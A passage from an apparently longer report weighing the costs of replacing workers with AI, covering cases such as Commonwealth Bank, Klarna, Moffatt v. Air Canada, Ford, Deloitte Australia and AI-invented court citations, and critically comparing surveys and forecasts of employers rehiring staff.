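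Even if the total had stayed level, 2,000 calls a week would probably not have justified 45 job cuts. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff. If they shared 50,000 calls a day equally, 2,000 calls a week would be the work of between 14 and 19 people. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and some staff answer messages instead of phones. A bot that finds out what a caller wants can also save time by shortening the calls that people still take. But the bank could have done this calculation with exact figures before it told staff they would lose their jobs.

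The failure was in planning, and the case is good evidence that a large, well-resourced company can overestimate how many people a bot replaces. Little can be learned from it about the quality of voice bots, even those of 2025, because no one published the bot's error rate, its escalations or the share of callers who rang back.

The bank has continued to automate, and by July 2026 a new system built with Microsoft was sorting more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. It sends simple questions to a chatbot, puts fraud disputes through a fixed procedure, and passes customers who seem vulnerable to a specialist, along with a summary of the conversation so far. Tarre reports the bank's claim that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended in the messaging channel with the enquiry resolved. This is close to a containment rate, and the bank did not say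 how many of those customers later phoned. The system is still much more carefully designed than one that only aims to keep customers away from people.

The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported in November that the Commonwealth Bank was expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. The union estimated that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs had disappeared in two years, with many moved abroad or replaced by AI. Moving a job from Sydney to Bengaluru is very different from replacing it with AI, because a person still does the work and the saving comes from the lower wage. Ed Husic, who chaired the parliamentary committee questioning the banks, complained about both practices, but nobody has published a count that separates them.

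### IBM's personnel agent

IBM's AI agent, AskHR, answers employees' questions about matters such as leave, pay and benefits, and does some of the paperwork. IBM says the agent handles 94% of routine queries and people deal with the rest. In May 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred people in the personnel department. He said total employment at IBM had risen because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople.

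In a more dramatic version that circulates widely, IBM dismissed 8,000 people, found that AI couldn't do their work and hired them back. Information Age repeats a version of this in one line without naming a source, and there appears to be no primary source. The story probably combines Krishna's statement from 2025 with one from May 2023, when he told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs. About 26,000 people had such jobs, and he said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years. That comes to 7,800 jobs, but it was a forecast and mostly concerned posts that IBM would leave empty.

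IBM shifted spending from personnel work to programming, with 200 fewer personnel staff and several hundred more programmers. This was not a reversal either, because the programmers were not hired to do the work of the staff IBM had replaced.

The 94% has the usual weakness of a containment rate, and it also leaves out the time employees spend getting answers. IBM loses no sales when the agent gives a poor answer, because employees can't switch to another personnel department the way customers can switch shops. But it still pays for the employees' time. If an engineer spends 20 minutes getting an answer from the agent that a colleague could have given in five, the personnel department's costs fall, and the extra 15 minutes go unnoticed in the engineering budget. To know whether the agent saves money for the company as a whole, IBM would have to count employees' time.

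IBM also has a commercial reason to publicise the case, because it sells the same kind of software to other firms. The figures may be accurate, but the company chose which ones to release.

### Dukaan and Salesforce

Dukaan, a small Indian company that makes software for online shops, was one of the earliest to boast about replacing staff with a chatbot. In July 2023 its chief executive, Suumit Shah, wrote on Twitter that he had laid off 90% of the support team, roughly two dozen people, because the chatbot did the work better. He said that customers now got a first reply instantly instead of after 1 minute 44 seconds, that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 2 hours 13 minutes to 3 minutes 12 seconds, and that support costs had fallen by about 85%.

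All of these figures came from Shah, and none shows whether the answers were correct. Many of the gains could be real, since a shopkeeper asking how to change a delivery charge is better off with an answer in three minutes than in two hours. But resolution time also falls when a bot closes a conversation that a worker would have kept open. If Dukaan's bot worked well enough in 2023, a current one should work better, and even a bad result then would be weak evidence about what a similar company could do now.

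Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made a much larger cut. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing much of the work. Newspapers reported this as 4,000 layoffs. Salesforce then said that the number of support cases had fallen, that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people to other departments, such as sales. It did not say how many of the 4,000 had left the company, or how many of those had left voluntarily.

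Salesforce sells Agentforce, the software that replaced the workers, so Benioff was also advertising it. In December 2025 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models over the year and were relying more on fixed rules in Agentforce for steps that had to happen the same way every time. A rule can make sure that a satisfaction survey goes out after every case, while a model may occasionally fail to send it. This correction to the software doesn't imply that Salesforce needed the 4,000 people back.

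### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. Its chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied within that time. Air Canada refused because its policy, set out on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after the journey.

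Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, mostly without lawyers.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case in February 2024, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link.

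Rivers rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the chatbot is part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information on the site, whether it comes from a fixed page or a conversation. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was right, and Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

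The ruling does not bind other courts, and it has often been cited for claims it doesn't support. Nothing in it suggests that Air Canada had dismissed anyone to replace them with the chatbot. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably an older, scripted kind, and its mistake is not evidence of how often language models get policies wrong. A human agent could have made the same mistake, and the airline would have been liable for that too.

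The principle still affects the cost of replacement, however, because a firm that replaces a worker with a chatbot remains legally responsible for what it tells customers. In the net-saving formula, this raises the outside loss from an escaped error. If every mistake cost the kitchen shop $800, its break-even rate would fall from 12.5% of answers to just under 1%. The average cost of a mistake is much lower than that, since few customers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. But a chatbot that gets a policy wrong can repeat the mistake to thousands of people, and any of them could keep a screenshot as evidence.

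### Replacements that lasted

Klarna's assistant was still expanding in late 2025, almost two years after its launch, and IBM's agent has been in use for longer. At both companies the AI took the routine questions and people kept the rest. Klarna mostly let its payroll shrink as people left, and IBM expanded elsewhere. Neither relied on mass dismissals in the department concerned. Avoiding such dismissals gives a firm time to discover that it needs some of its people. The Commonwealth Bank tried to remove 45 workers within weeks of introducing a bot, and had to reverse the decision almost as quickly.

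A firm will keep so-so automation as long as it costs slightly less than the workers did, and the customers of a bank or payments company may put up with worse service because switching is a nuisance. Long use shows that managers think the system is worth its cost. It is stronger evidence than an announcement after one month, because complaints, repairs and the need for extra staff have had time to affect the budget. But it doesn't show that the AI solves as many problems as the people did. Showing that requires a comparison like Alibaba's randomised trial.

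### Why published cases are a biased sample

Suppose 1,000 firms replace support workers with chatbots, and 100 of the replacements fail. If the press reports one in five of the failures and one in fifty of the successes, readers will see 20 failures and 18 successes. More than half of the published cases will be failures, although only a tenth of the replacements failed.

The press is more likely to report a failure than a success because something has usually forced the failure into the open. Moffatt had a screenshot and access to an inexpensive tribunal. The Commonwealth Bank's workers belonged to a union with roughly 22,000 members, which could demand the call figures and bring a dispute. A contractor's employees in another country, who did much of the work that Klarna automated, seldom have that kind of help. If their employer cut too many of them and the remaining staff could not keep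 up, the press would probably never report it. Many failures therefore go unreported too, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

Firms publicise successes when they have something to gain from doing so. Klarna was preparing to sell shares, and IBM and Salesforce sell AI agents. The announcements also tend to come early. After one month, Klarna knew how many conversations its assistant had held, but not how many customers would leave over the following year. Its chief executive was talking about lower quality 15 months later. A firm whose chatbot handles half of its enquiries adequately has no reason to announce it, and reporters have little reason to write about it.

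Retelling makes the bias worse. The claim that IBM rehired 8,000 people is more memorable than the fact that it replaced a couple of hundred, and "Klarna reverses course" is a better headline than "Klarna adds some people". Someone who collects examples of reversals from news articles may count the same few companies many times and include reversals that never happened.

Company accounts are less prone to these problems. Klarna's prospectus listed its spending on customer service and operations for each of three years. The figures only partly supported its claims about AI, because the cost was already falling before Klarna introduced the chatbot. Klarna's results for the second quarter of 2026 show that the cost grew more slowly than purchases after the company started hiring people again.

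## Case reports from engineering, consulting, publishing and law

In engineering, consulting, publishing and law, an uncaught error can stay hidden for a long time, and repairing it can cost far more than the labour that AI saved. A customer who gets the wrong refund usually complains within days, but a driver may own a car for three years before a badly designed part fails, and a government department can act on a consultant's report without anyone looking up the footnotes. In most of the famous cases, people kept their jobs but skipped a check, though these cases are often described as AI replacing workers.

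### Ford

In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the company had added about 350 veteran engineers over three years because its automated quality systems had fallen short. Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" believed that AI alone would give it a high-quality product (Quartz, 2026). The engineers, whom Ford calls "grey beards", review designs before production, teach junior staff and reprogram the AI tools.

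In many retellings, Ford sacked its engineers, gave their work to AI and then begged them to return. Bradley (2026) wrote in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford had "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), makes nearly the same claim. The database classed some articles about the announcement as reports of harm caused by AI and others as background information.

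There is no good evidence that Ford dismissed engineers because of AI. According to Assembly Magazine, Poon said that many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before their knowledge reached the AI systems. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) notes that he was vague about why they left, and that Ford has shed roughly 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring in which Ford cut 7,000 jobs to become less bureaucratic, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

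Only some of the 350 had worked at Ford before. Others came from suppliers, and Ford has not said how many there were of each. In a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent".

The AI systems that Ford has described in detail are not chatbots. MENA TECH describes two of them, AiTriz and MAIVS, which use live video and smartphone pictures to check that workers have fitted the right trim and plugged in every electrical connection. These probably aren't the systems that disappointed Ford either, because AiTriz was introduced in December 2024, well after Ford began recruiting, and Ford counts its cameras among the reasons quality has improved. It now has more than 1,000 of them in 33 plants, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg,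 2026).

Poon complained about tools that took in Ford's design requirements. Ford has not said what kind of software these were. They may have included a language model, but if Ford already regretted them in 2023, it would have been a very early one. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a language model can do in an engineering department in late 2026, but better evidence about what happens when a company automates checks after its experts have left.

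Ford's quality has since improved on at least one measure, the research firm J.D. Power's survey of problems owners have in the first 90 days. Ford ranked 23rd in 2023, tenth in 2025 and first among mainstream brands in 2026, when owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles.

The savings are harder to quantify. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that falling warranty and recall costs were contributing to "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" in savings. The National CIO Review's *Ford's Operational Edge* reports that warranty costs in the third quarter of 2025 were about $450 million lower than a year earlier. In October 2026 the Morningstar analyst David Whiston, in *Ford Earnings*, also thought Ford was doing well on warranty costs, but gave no figure.

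If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, all 350 cost about $88 million. They would pay for themselves if they were responsible for a fifth of the fall in that one quarter. But Ford also credited stricter design reviews and AI that detects defects, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

### Deloitte Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, for about A$440,000. Seven weeks later a journalist sent the department a list of references in the report that seemed not to exist. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, had noticed the errors and alerted the press, according to Fortune (2025).

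The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the correspondence. Deloitte had attributed two books, cited on six pages, to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. It had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. The complaint added that Deloitte used the article to support a point about software design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

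The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to summarise a court case and to complete and format the citations, and admitted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department objected that Deloitte's staff had blamed poor transcription and never mentioned AI. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In October Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

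There is no sign that Deloitte had replaced anyone. Its consultants gave a tedious task to AI and did not check the result. If this saved them 80 hours at A$200 an hour, a generous estimate for formatting footnotes, the saving would be A$16,000. The final instalment alone is about six times that. Deloitte also had to pay for an independent review under its chief risk officer, and news outlets around the world covered the story.

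Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the report was mainly about a computer system and the false references were mostly legal. But Rudge would have had little chance of finding any AI mistakes in the analysis of government code, because outsiders can't repeat that analysis as easily as they can look up a book in a library catalogue.

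### CNET and the Chicago Sun-Times

In November 2022 the technology news site CNET began publishing personal finance articles drafted by software. Two months later another news site, Futurism, noticed the practice and then found elementary mistakes. According to one article, $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41.

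CNET used software to draft the articles but kept its editors, who were supposed to check each one before publication. The editors let through errors that they would probably have questioned in a trainee's work. CNET laid off about a dozen people that March but said technology was not the reason. If the software saved two hours of writing on each of the 77 articles, it saved 154 hours, or roughly a month of one journalist's time. Checking all the articles again and correcting 41 of them could easily have taken as long.

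The software of 2022 was very weak by current standards, and a model from late 2026 would be very unlikely to make the savings mistake. A better documented case comes from May 2025, when the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented books to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, and gave plausible descriptions of them.

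The list was part of a supplement that the *Sun-Times* had bought from King Features, which sells material to many papers. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, said he had used AI for research and had not checked what it gave him. The newspaper's managers said they had assumed that King Features edited the supplement. Readers spotted the invented books within days. The *Sun-Times* promised not to charge subscribers for the supplement, and King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

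The *Sun-Times* had lost about a fifth of its staff through voluntary redundancies two months earlier, and many commentators linked those departures to the errors in the supplement. The link is doubtful, because the newspaper did not usually edit supplements it bought. The case is better evidence about outsourcing, where each company can believe that another has done the checking.

### Invented citations in court

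This kind of error is easiest to study in courts because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions in which somebody relied on material that AI had made up, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. According to the legal software company Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

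| Date | Cases listed | Average new cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The two earlier counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The title was right at the time, but the rate has since levelled off. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Charlotin was already finding five or six new cases a day in December 2025, and the average since then is about five. If more people now use AI to write legal documents, the share that go wrong may be falling. The database can't show whether it is, because it doesn't count filings in which AI caused no trouble, and it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

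Many of the people in the database had no lawyer. For them a chatbot may have replaced a lawyer they couldn't afford, so the fair comparison is with what they would have written alone. Charlotin thinks that AI has improved access to justice despite the invented cases. But the lawyers in the database had the training to check citations and charged clients for their work, yet submitted it unread or barely read.

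Penalties vary widely. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 himself. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. A Massachusetts federal judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. These cases reached the legal press, so the ordinary penalty may be milder.

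Opposing lawyers often bear the cost first, because they spend hours looking for cases that don't exist. Courts also spend time on these filings, and nobody reimburses them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer ordered to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. They had already tried to collect the money from him directly, and the judge found that he had given them the "runaround". The judge had also imposed sanctions that ended the case, which also penalized the client. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer for submitting police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

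Checking the citations would have been cheap. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to look up, the check takes $500 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Skipping it saves money only if the chance of a $39,000 penalty is below about 1.3%. For a $3,000 penalty, that threshold rises to about 17%, so a lawyer who considers only the fine might decide not to check, although few would want the publicity.

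Software can catch many invented cases by looking up each citation in a database. Errors in how the AI describes a real case are harder to detect. The lawyer who paid $2,500 had cited real cases but attributed false quotations to them. When he learned of the problem, he took out the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions in place. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but he hadn't compared his argument with the decisions.

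Specialist research tools, which retrieve legal documents before answering, also made mistakes of this kind. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17–33%. They tested early versions of the tools, and current ones should do better. UNC Law Library also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

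### Who found the errors and what they cost

| Case | What AI did | Who found the errors | How late | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Took over part of the checking | Owners, dealers and Ford | Up to several years | About $88 million a year for specialists, at an assumed $250,000 each |
| Deloitte | Helped staff with citations and a case summary | An outside academic | Seven weeks | About six times the assumed saving, plus a review |
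| CNET | Drafted articles that editors checked | Another news site | Up to two months | Perhaps as much as the saving |
| *Sun-Times* | Did a freelancer's research | Readers | A few days | Unpublished |
| Court filings | Helped lawyers, who skipped the check | Opposing lawyers and judges | Usually during the case | $2,500 to $39,000, against about $500 for checking |

Unpaid outsiders found the mistakes at Deloitte, CNET and the *Sun-Times*. This partly reflects bias in which cases the press reports, but it also means that the known errors are the kind outsiders can check, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. If an AI had left an important argument out of a brief, or chosen a poor method for a consultant's analysis, outsiders would have had nothing to look up, and the error would not appear in the public record.

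The ratios in the last column cover only work that went wrong, so they can't show whether using AI loses money overall. If AI saves Deloitte A$16,000 per report and one report in a hundred leads to a refund of A$97,587, refunds average less than A$1,000 per report. Deloitte would lose money only if more than about one report in six led to such a refund. Damage to its reputation would lower that threshold, but Deloitte's calculation doesn't include the client's losses. Firms therefore have some reason to accept a higher error rate than their clients would.

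### How firms lose the ability to notice mistakes

An engineer who has seen a certain hinge fail can reject it when it appears in a drawing. Software that checks the drawing against written requirements will pass the hinge unless someone has added a requirement that rules it out. When the engineer leaves, the company loses that judgement and the person who would have noticed what the software missed.

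Suppose a checking tool misses 20 design faults a year, and experienced engineers catch 15 of them before production. The company then has 15 recorded failures it can use to improve the tool. If the engineers leave and their juniors catch only two of the faults, the company records only two failures. The tool appears to have improved, but the number of faults reaching customers has risen from five to 18. Until the warranty claims arrive, managers may think they were right to let the engineers go.

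Ford's experience fits this account in several ways. Poon said that experienced people had left before the systems captured what they knew, and that the tools were only as good as the information they were given. As the theory would suggest, Ford had the new specialists find faults and improve the tools. Carscoops gives the example of Samuel Matt, whose team found during early testing that part of a manual tailgate closure on a new version of the Explorer did not work. Fixing it then was much cheaper than recalling the cars.

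But the evidence can't show that the specialists caused the improvement. In 2023 Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager. It lengthened its vehicle tests to the equivalent of 15 years of use, created a 40-person team for software quality and added more than 100,000 automated software tests. Any of these changes could have moved it up the rankings. The account also comes from executives explaining the success of their own programme.

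Even if lost expertise was the problem, Ford was able to buy or rebuild it within three years, partly because suppliers and other carmakers had kept training engineers. If a whole industry stopped hiring juniors, as Catalini and colleagues fear, there would be fewer veterans to recruit. Rosenholtz suspects that the specialists are training their own replacements. This may be partly right, since a lesson they put into the software stays there after they retire. But new engines, batteries and suppliers will bring new faults, and someone will have to recognise them the first time they appear.

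Recalls would be a better test than a survey of the first 90 days, but they take longer to give a result. By late June 2026 Ford had issued 51 that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, and led all US carmakers in recalls. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, Ford told investors that recalls peak when a vehicle is three to five years old. Many of the cars Ford is recalling now were therefore designed before the specialists arrived, and recalls of the cars it launched in 2024 will peak between 2027 and 2029.

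## Surveys: reversed layoffs, regret and time spent on correction

Klarna and Ford made the news when they hired more people, but a few well-known cases can't show how often employers regret replacing staff with AI. Since 2025, several firms have surveyed hundreds or thousands of managers and workers about this. Their results differ so much that some must be wrong. Other surveys have asked office workers how much time they spend correcting AI output.

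### Employers who regretted cuts or reversed them

The most quoted figure, the 55% of employers who supposedly regret laying people off for AI, comes from Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, had a research firm survey 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in February and March 2025. Of these, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of all the leaders, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies.

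"Wrong decisions" is also a weaker term than "regret", because a leader who laid off the wrong ten people out of a hundred made a wrong decision even if the AI does the work well.

Many articles credit the figure to Forrester, a research and advisory firm. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* is one, and Recruiting News Network says the figure comes from Forrester's own survey of leaders. Forrester forecast in late 2025 that half of all layoffs attributed to AI would be reversed, and it probably quoted Orgvue's number alongside the forecast. Readers in 2026 may therefore mistake the number for a new finding that supports the forecast, but it concerns decisions that leaders made by early 2025, when AI was much weaker.

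Careerminds, which helps dismissed employees find new jobs, surveyed 600 personnel professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months and asked them about rehiring (*AI-led layoffs*, 2026). The survey ran for three days in February 2026, according to HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs*. Nearly 79% attributed recent layoffs to "technological advancements" such as AI, a phrase that also covers ordinary software. Among organisations that had made such layoffs, 32.7% had already rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 35.6% for more than half.

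On average, organisations brought back between 26% and about 60% of the roles they had cut, depending on whether each rehired the fewest or the most people its survey answer allows. These averages count every organisation equally, whether it cut five posts or 5,000.

Careerminds' headlines overstate its data. According to one, 75% of organisations found that the redundancies cost more than they saved, but only 30.9% reported that. Another 42.4% broke even, and 26.7% saved money overall. The question was about the cost of bringing roles back, so the results may exclude organisations that never needed to do so.

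Careerminds also reported that nine in ten respondents would do things differently. That figure combines the 41.2% who would definitely take another approach with the 50.3% who would make selective changes, and most managers would change something about any large project. Asked whether the AI had met expectations, 21.4% said it had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and 66.1% said it had replaced some of them. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

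Just over half of the respondents said their organisation had rehired within six months, and only 2.1% said it had waited more than a year. The rehiring looks fast partly because Careerminds chose people who had made layoffs in the past year, and most slow reversals had not had time to happen.

Robert Half, a recruitment company, found fewer reversals. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. Rework, a software company's blog, cites a Robert Half figure of 29% for companies that had rehired some of the people they laid off. In Careerminds' survey, 68% of organisations had refilled at least a quarter of the roles.

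Ordinary staff turnover could explain some of the gap. A company with 400 support workers might dismiss 100 when it introduces a chatbot. If a quarter of the remaining 300 leave within a year, it will hire 75 replacements to keep the team at 300. A personnel manager could reasonably report that the company has rehired for three-quarters of the roles it cut, since the new hires have the same job title as the dismissed workers. A hiring manager asked whether the company "had to reinstate" those roles could just as reasonably say no, since the team is still at 300.

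Companies may also reinstate roles because demand has grown, even if the AI works as planned. In Robert Half's US survey, 40% of the managers who reinstated roles said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, and 39% mentioned growing demand. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports that 38% of employers cited demand and 35% said productivity gains were smaller than expected.

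### SHL's one in five workers

In October 2026 SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, published a survey of workers. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that a research firm questioned 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. Among the American respondents, 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI or laid them off because of it, and had later asked them back, compared with 13% of the British respondents.

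SHL's percentage is a share of all the American respondents, including those whom AI never replaced, which makes it very hard to believe. Fortune's headline on Hong's article, "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", presented it as a share of replaced workers only. That would be a believable number, lower than Robert Half's.

SHL's figure of 19.1% amounts to about 197 of the 1,029 Americans in its survey. Among the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States, the same share would be about 31 million. Employers there have attributed about 214,000 announced job cuts to AI since 2023. Even if they had asked every one of those people back, SHL should have found only one or two of them in a sample of that size.

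The comparison is harsh because employers never announce most layoffs. The US government's monthly survey of employers counted roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month in 2025, for all reasons. Even by that count, 31 million layoffs that were caused by AI and that employers changed their minds about would equal every layoff in the country for a year and a half.

Employers' own accounts also make the figure of 31 million unlikely. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 14% of respondents in 2026 said AI had reduced their organisation's workforce over the previous year, and two-thirds reported little or no change. A company that cut people and rehired them within the year might report no change, but this would have to be extremely common for there to be 31 million cases.

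Some of SHL's respondents may have meant that AI took over one of their tasks and that a manager later gave it back. Others may have answered carelessly. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in an online survey of volunteers claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers distort results most when the experience in question is rare. If 1% of workers have had it and 10% of the rest tick the box by mistake, the result will be about 11%. The SHL figure was highest among workers aged 18 to 24, at 24%. This fits with careless answering, but young people also hold many of the entry-level jobs that employers say they cut first.

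SHL's other results have the same problem. It reported that 51% of returning workers would want a substantial pay rise, 42% would want job security guarantees and 40% would want openness about how the employer would use AI in their role. If most of these people had never lost a job to AI, they were describing what they would want in an imaginary situation.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | Share of whom |
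|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, early 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders | 55% made wrong decisions about redundancies | The 39% who had cut staff for AI |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 personnel professionals | 68% rehired for at least a quarter of the roles | Organisations with layoffs put down to technology |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers | 32% had to reinstate roles | Those whose organisations had cut positions for AI |
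| SHL, June–July 2026 | 1,029 US workers | 19.1% replaced and asked back | All US respondents |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Respondents to its global survey | 14% reported job reductions due to AI | All respondents |

### Forecasts of rehiring

Journalists often present forecasts alongside these findings as if they were the same kind of evidence. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI, at greater cost. The title of Gartner's announcement limits the prediction to organisations that don't overhaul their workforce planning, and Gartner offers a framework for doing so. SmarterArticles reports that a Gartner analyst put the figure closer to 40% for large enterprises.

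Forrester predicted that half of the layoffs attributed to AI would be quietly reversed, and Careerminds gives the deadline as 2027. According to TNW, Forrester expects the jobs to come back offshore or at significantly lower wages. Gartner, by contrast, expects employers to pay more for the people they bring back. Both could happen in different occupations, but no survey described here measured what rehired people were paid.

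Gartner's forecast for 2029 can't be judged yet, and its earlier one, which Rework describes as a prediction that half of companies would rehire, runs to 2027. Forrester's has less than a month left if "by 2027" means by the end of 2026, but the available figures aren't enough to tell whether it was right. Robert Half's 32% is a share of employers, some of whom may have reinstated only one role. Careerminds' figures are for roles, but the possible range of 26% to 60% includes both Forrester's half and Gartner's 30%. If employers have already refilled 30% of the posts, what Gartner forecast for 2029 could have happened by February 2026.

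Gartner also found, according to Fortune (2026), that the companies with the highest gains used AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright. Better-managed companies may be more likely to use AI this way and more likely to gain from any technology, so the comparison doesn't establish that keeping the workers caused the gains.

### How many layoffs are due to AI

Calculating a rate of reversal requires knowing how many jobs employers cut because of AI. The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers and counts the job cuts US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published on 3 December, gives 75,321 cuts for November and 692,510 for the first 11 months of the year. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports the AI figures from the same count.

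| Period | Announced US cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | Under 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The number of job cuts attributed to AI has grown, but AI's share of all cuts has grown faster, because total cuts fell by 41% from the same period of 2025. Government accounted for more than half of that fall, with its cuts down 92%.

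The count covers plans, some of which extend over years. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, which suggests that a few large announcements can dominate a month. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Its home state, Ohio, accounted for 15,790 of that month's cuts, so its plan probably makes up much of the total. Many of the people in those jobs will still be working there in 2028, and automation in factories and warehouses is very different from a chatbot that answers letters. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger's chief revenue officer said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

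The employers also choose which reason to give for each cut. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is not an independent measure of what caused the cuts. Some employers may name AI because it sounds better than weak sales. An economist at the labour data firm Lightcast told the magazine that the labour data did not show mass replacement of workers. An employer survey described by HRTechEdge found that economic pressure was causing more layoffs than AI.

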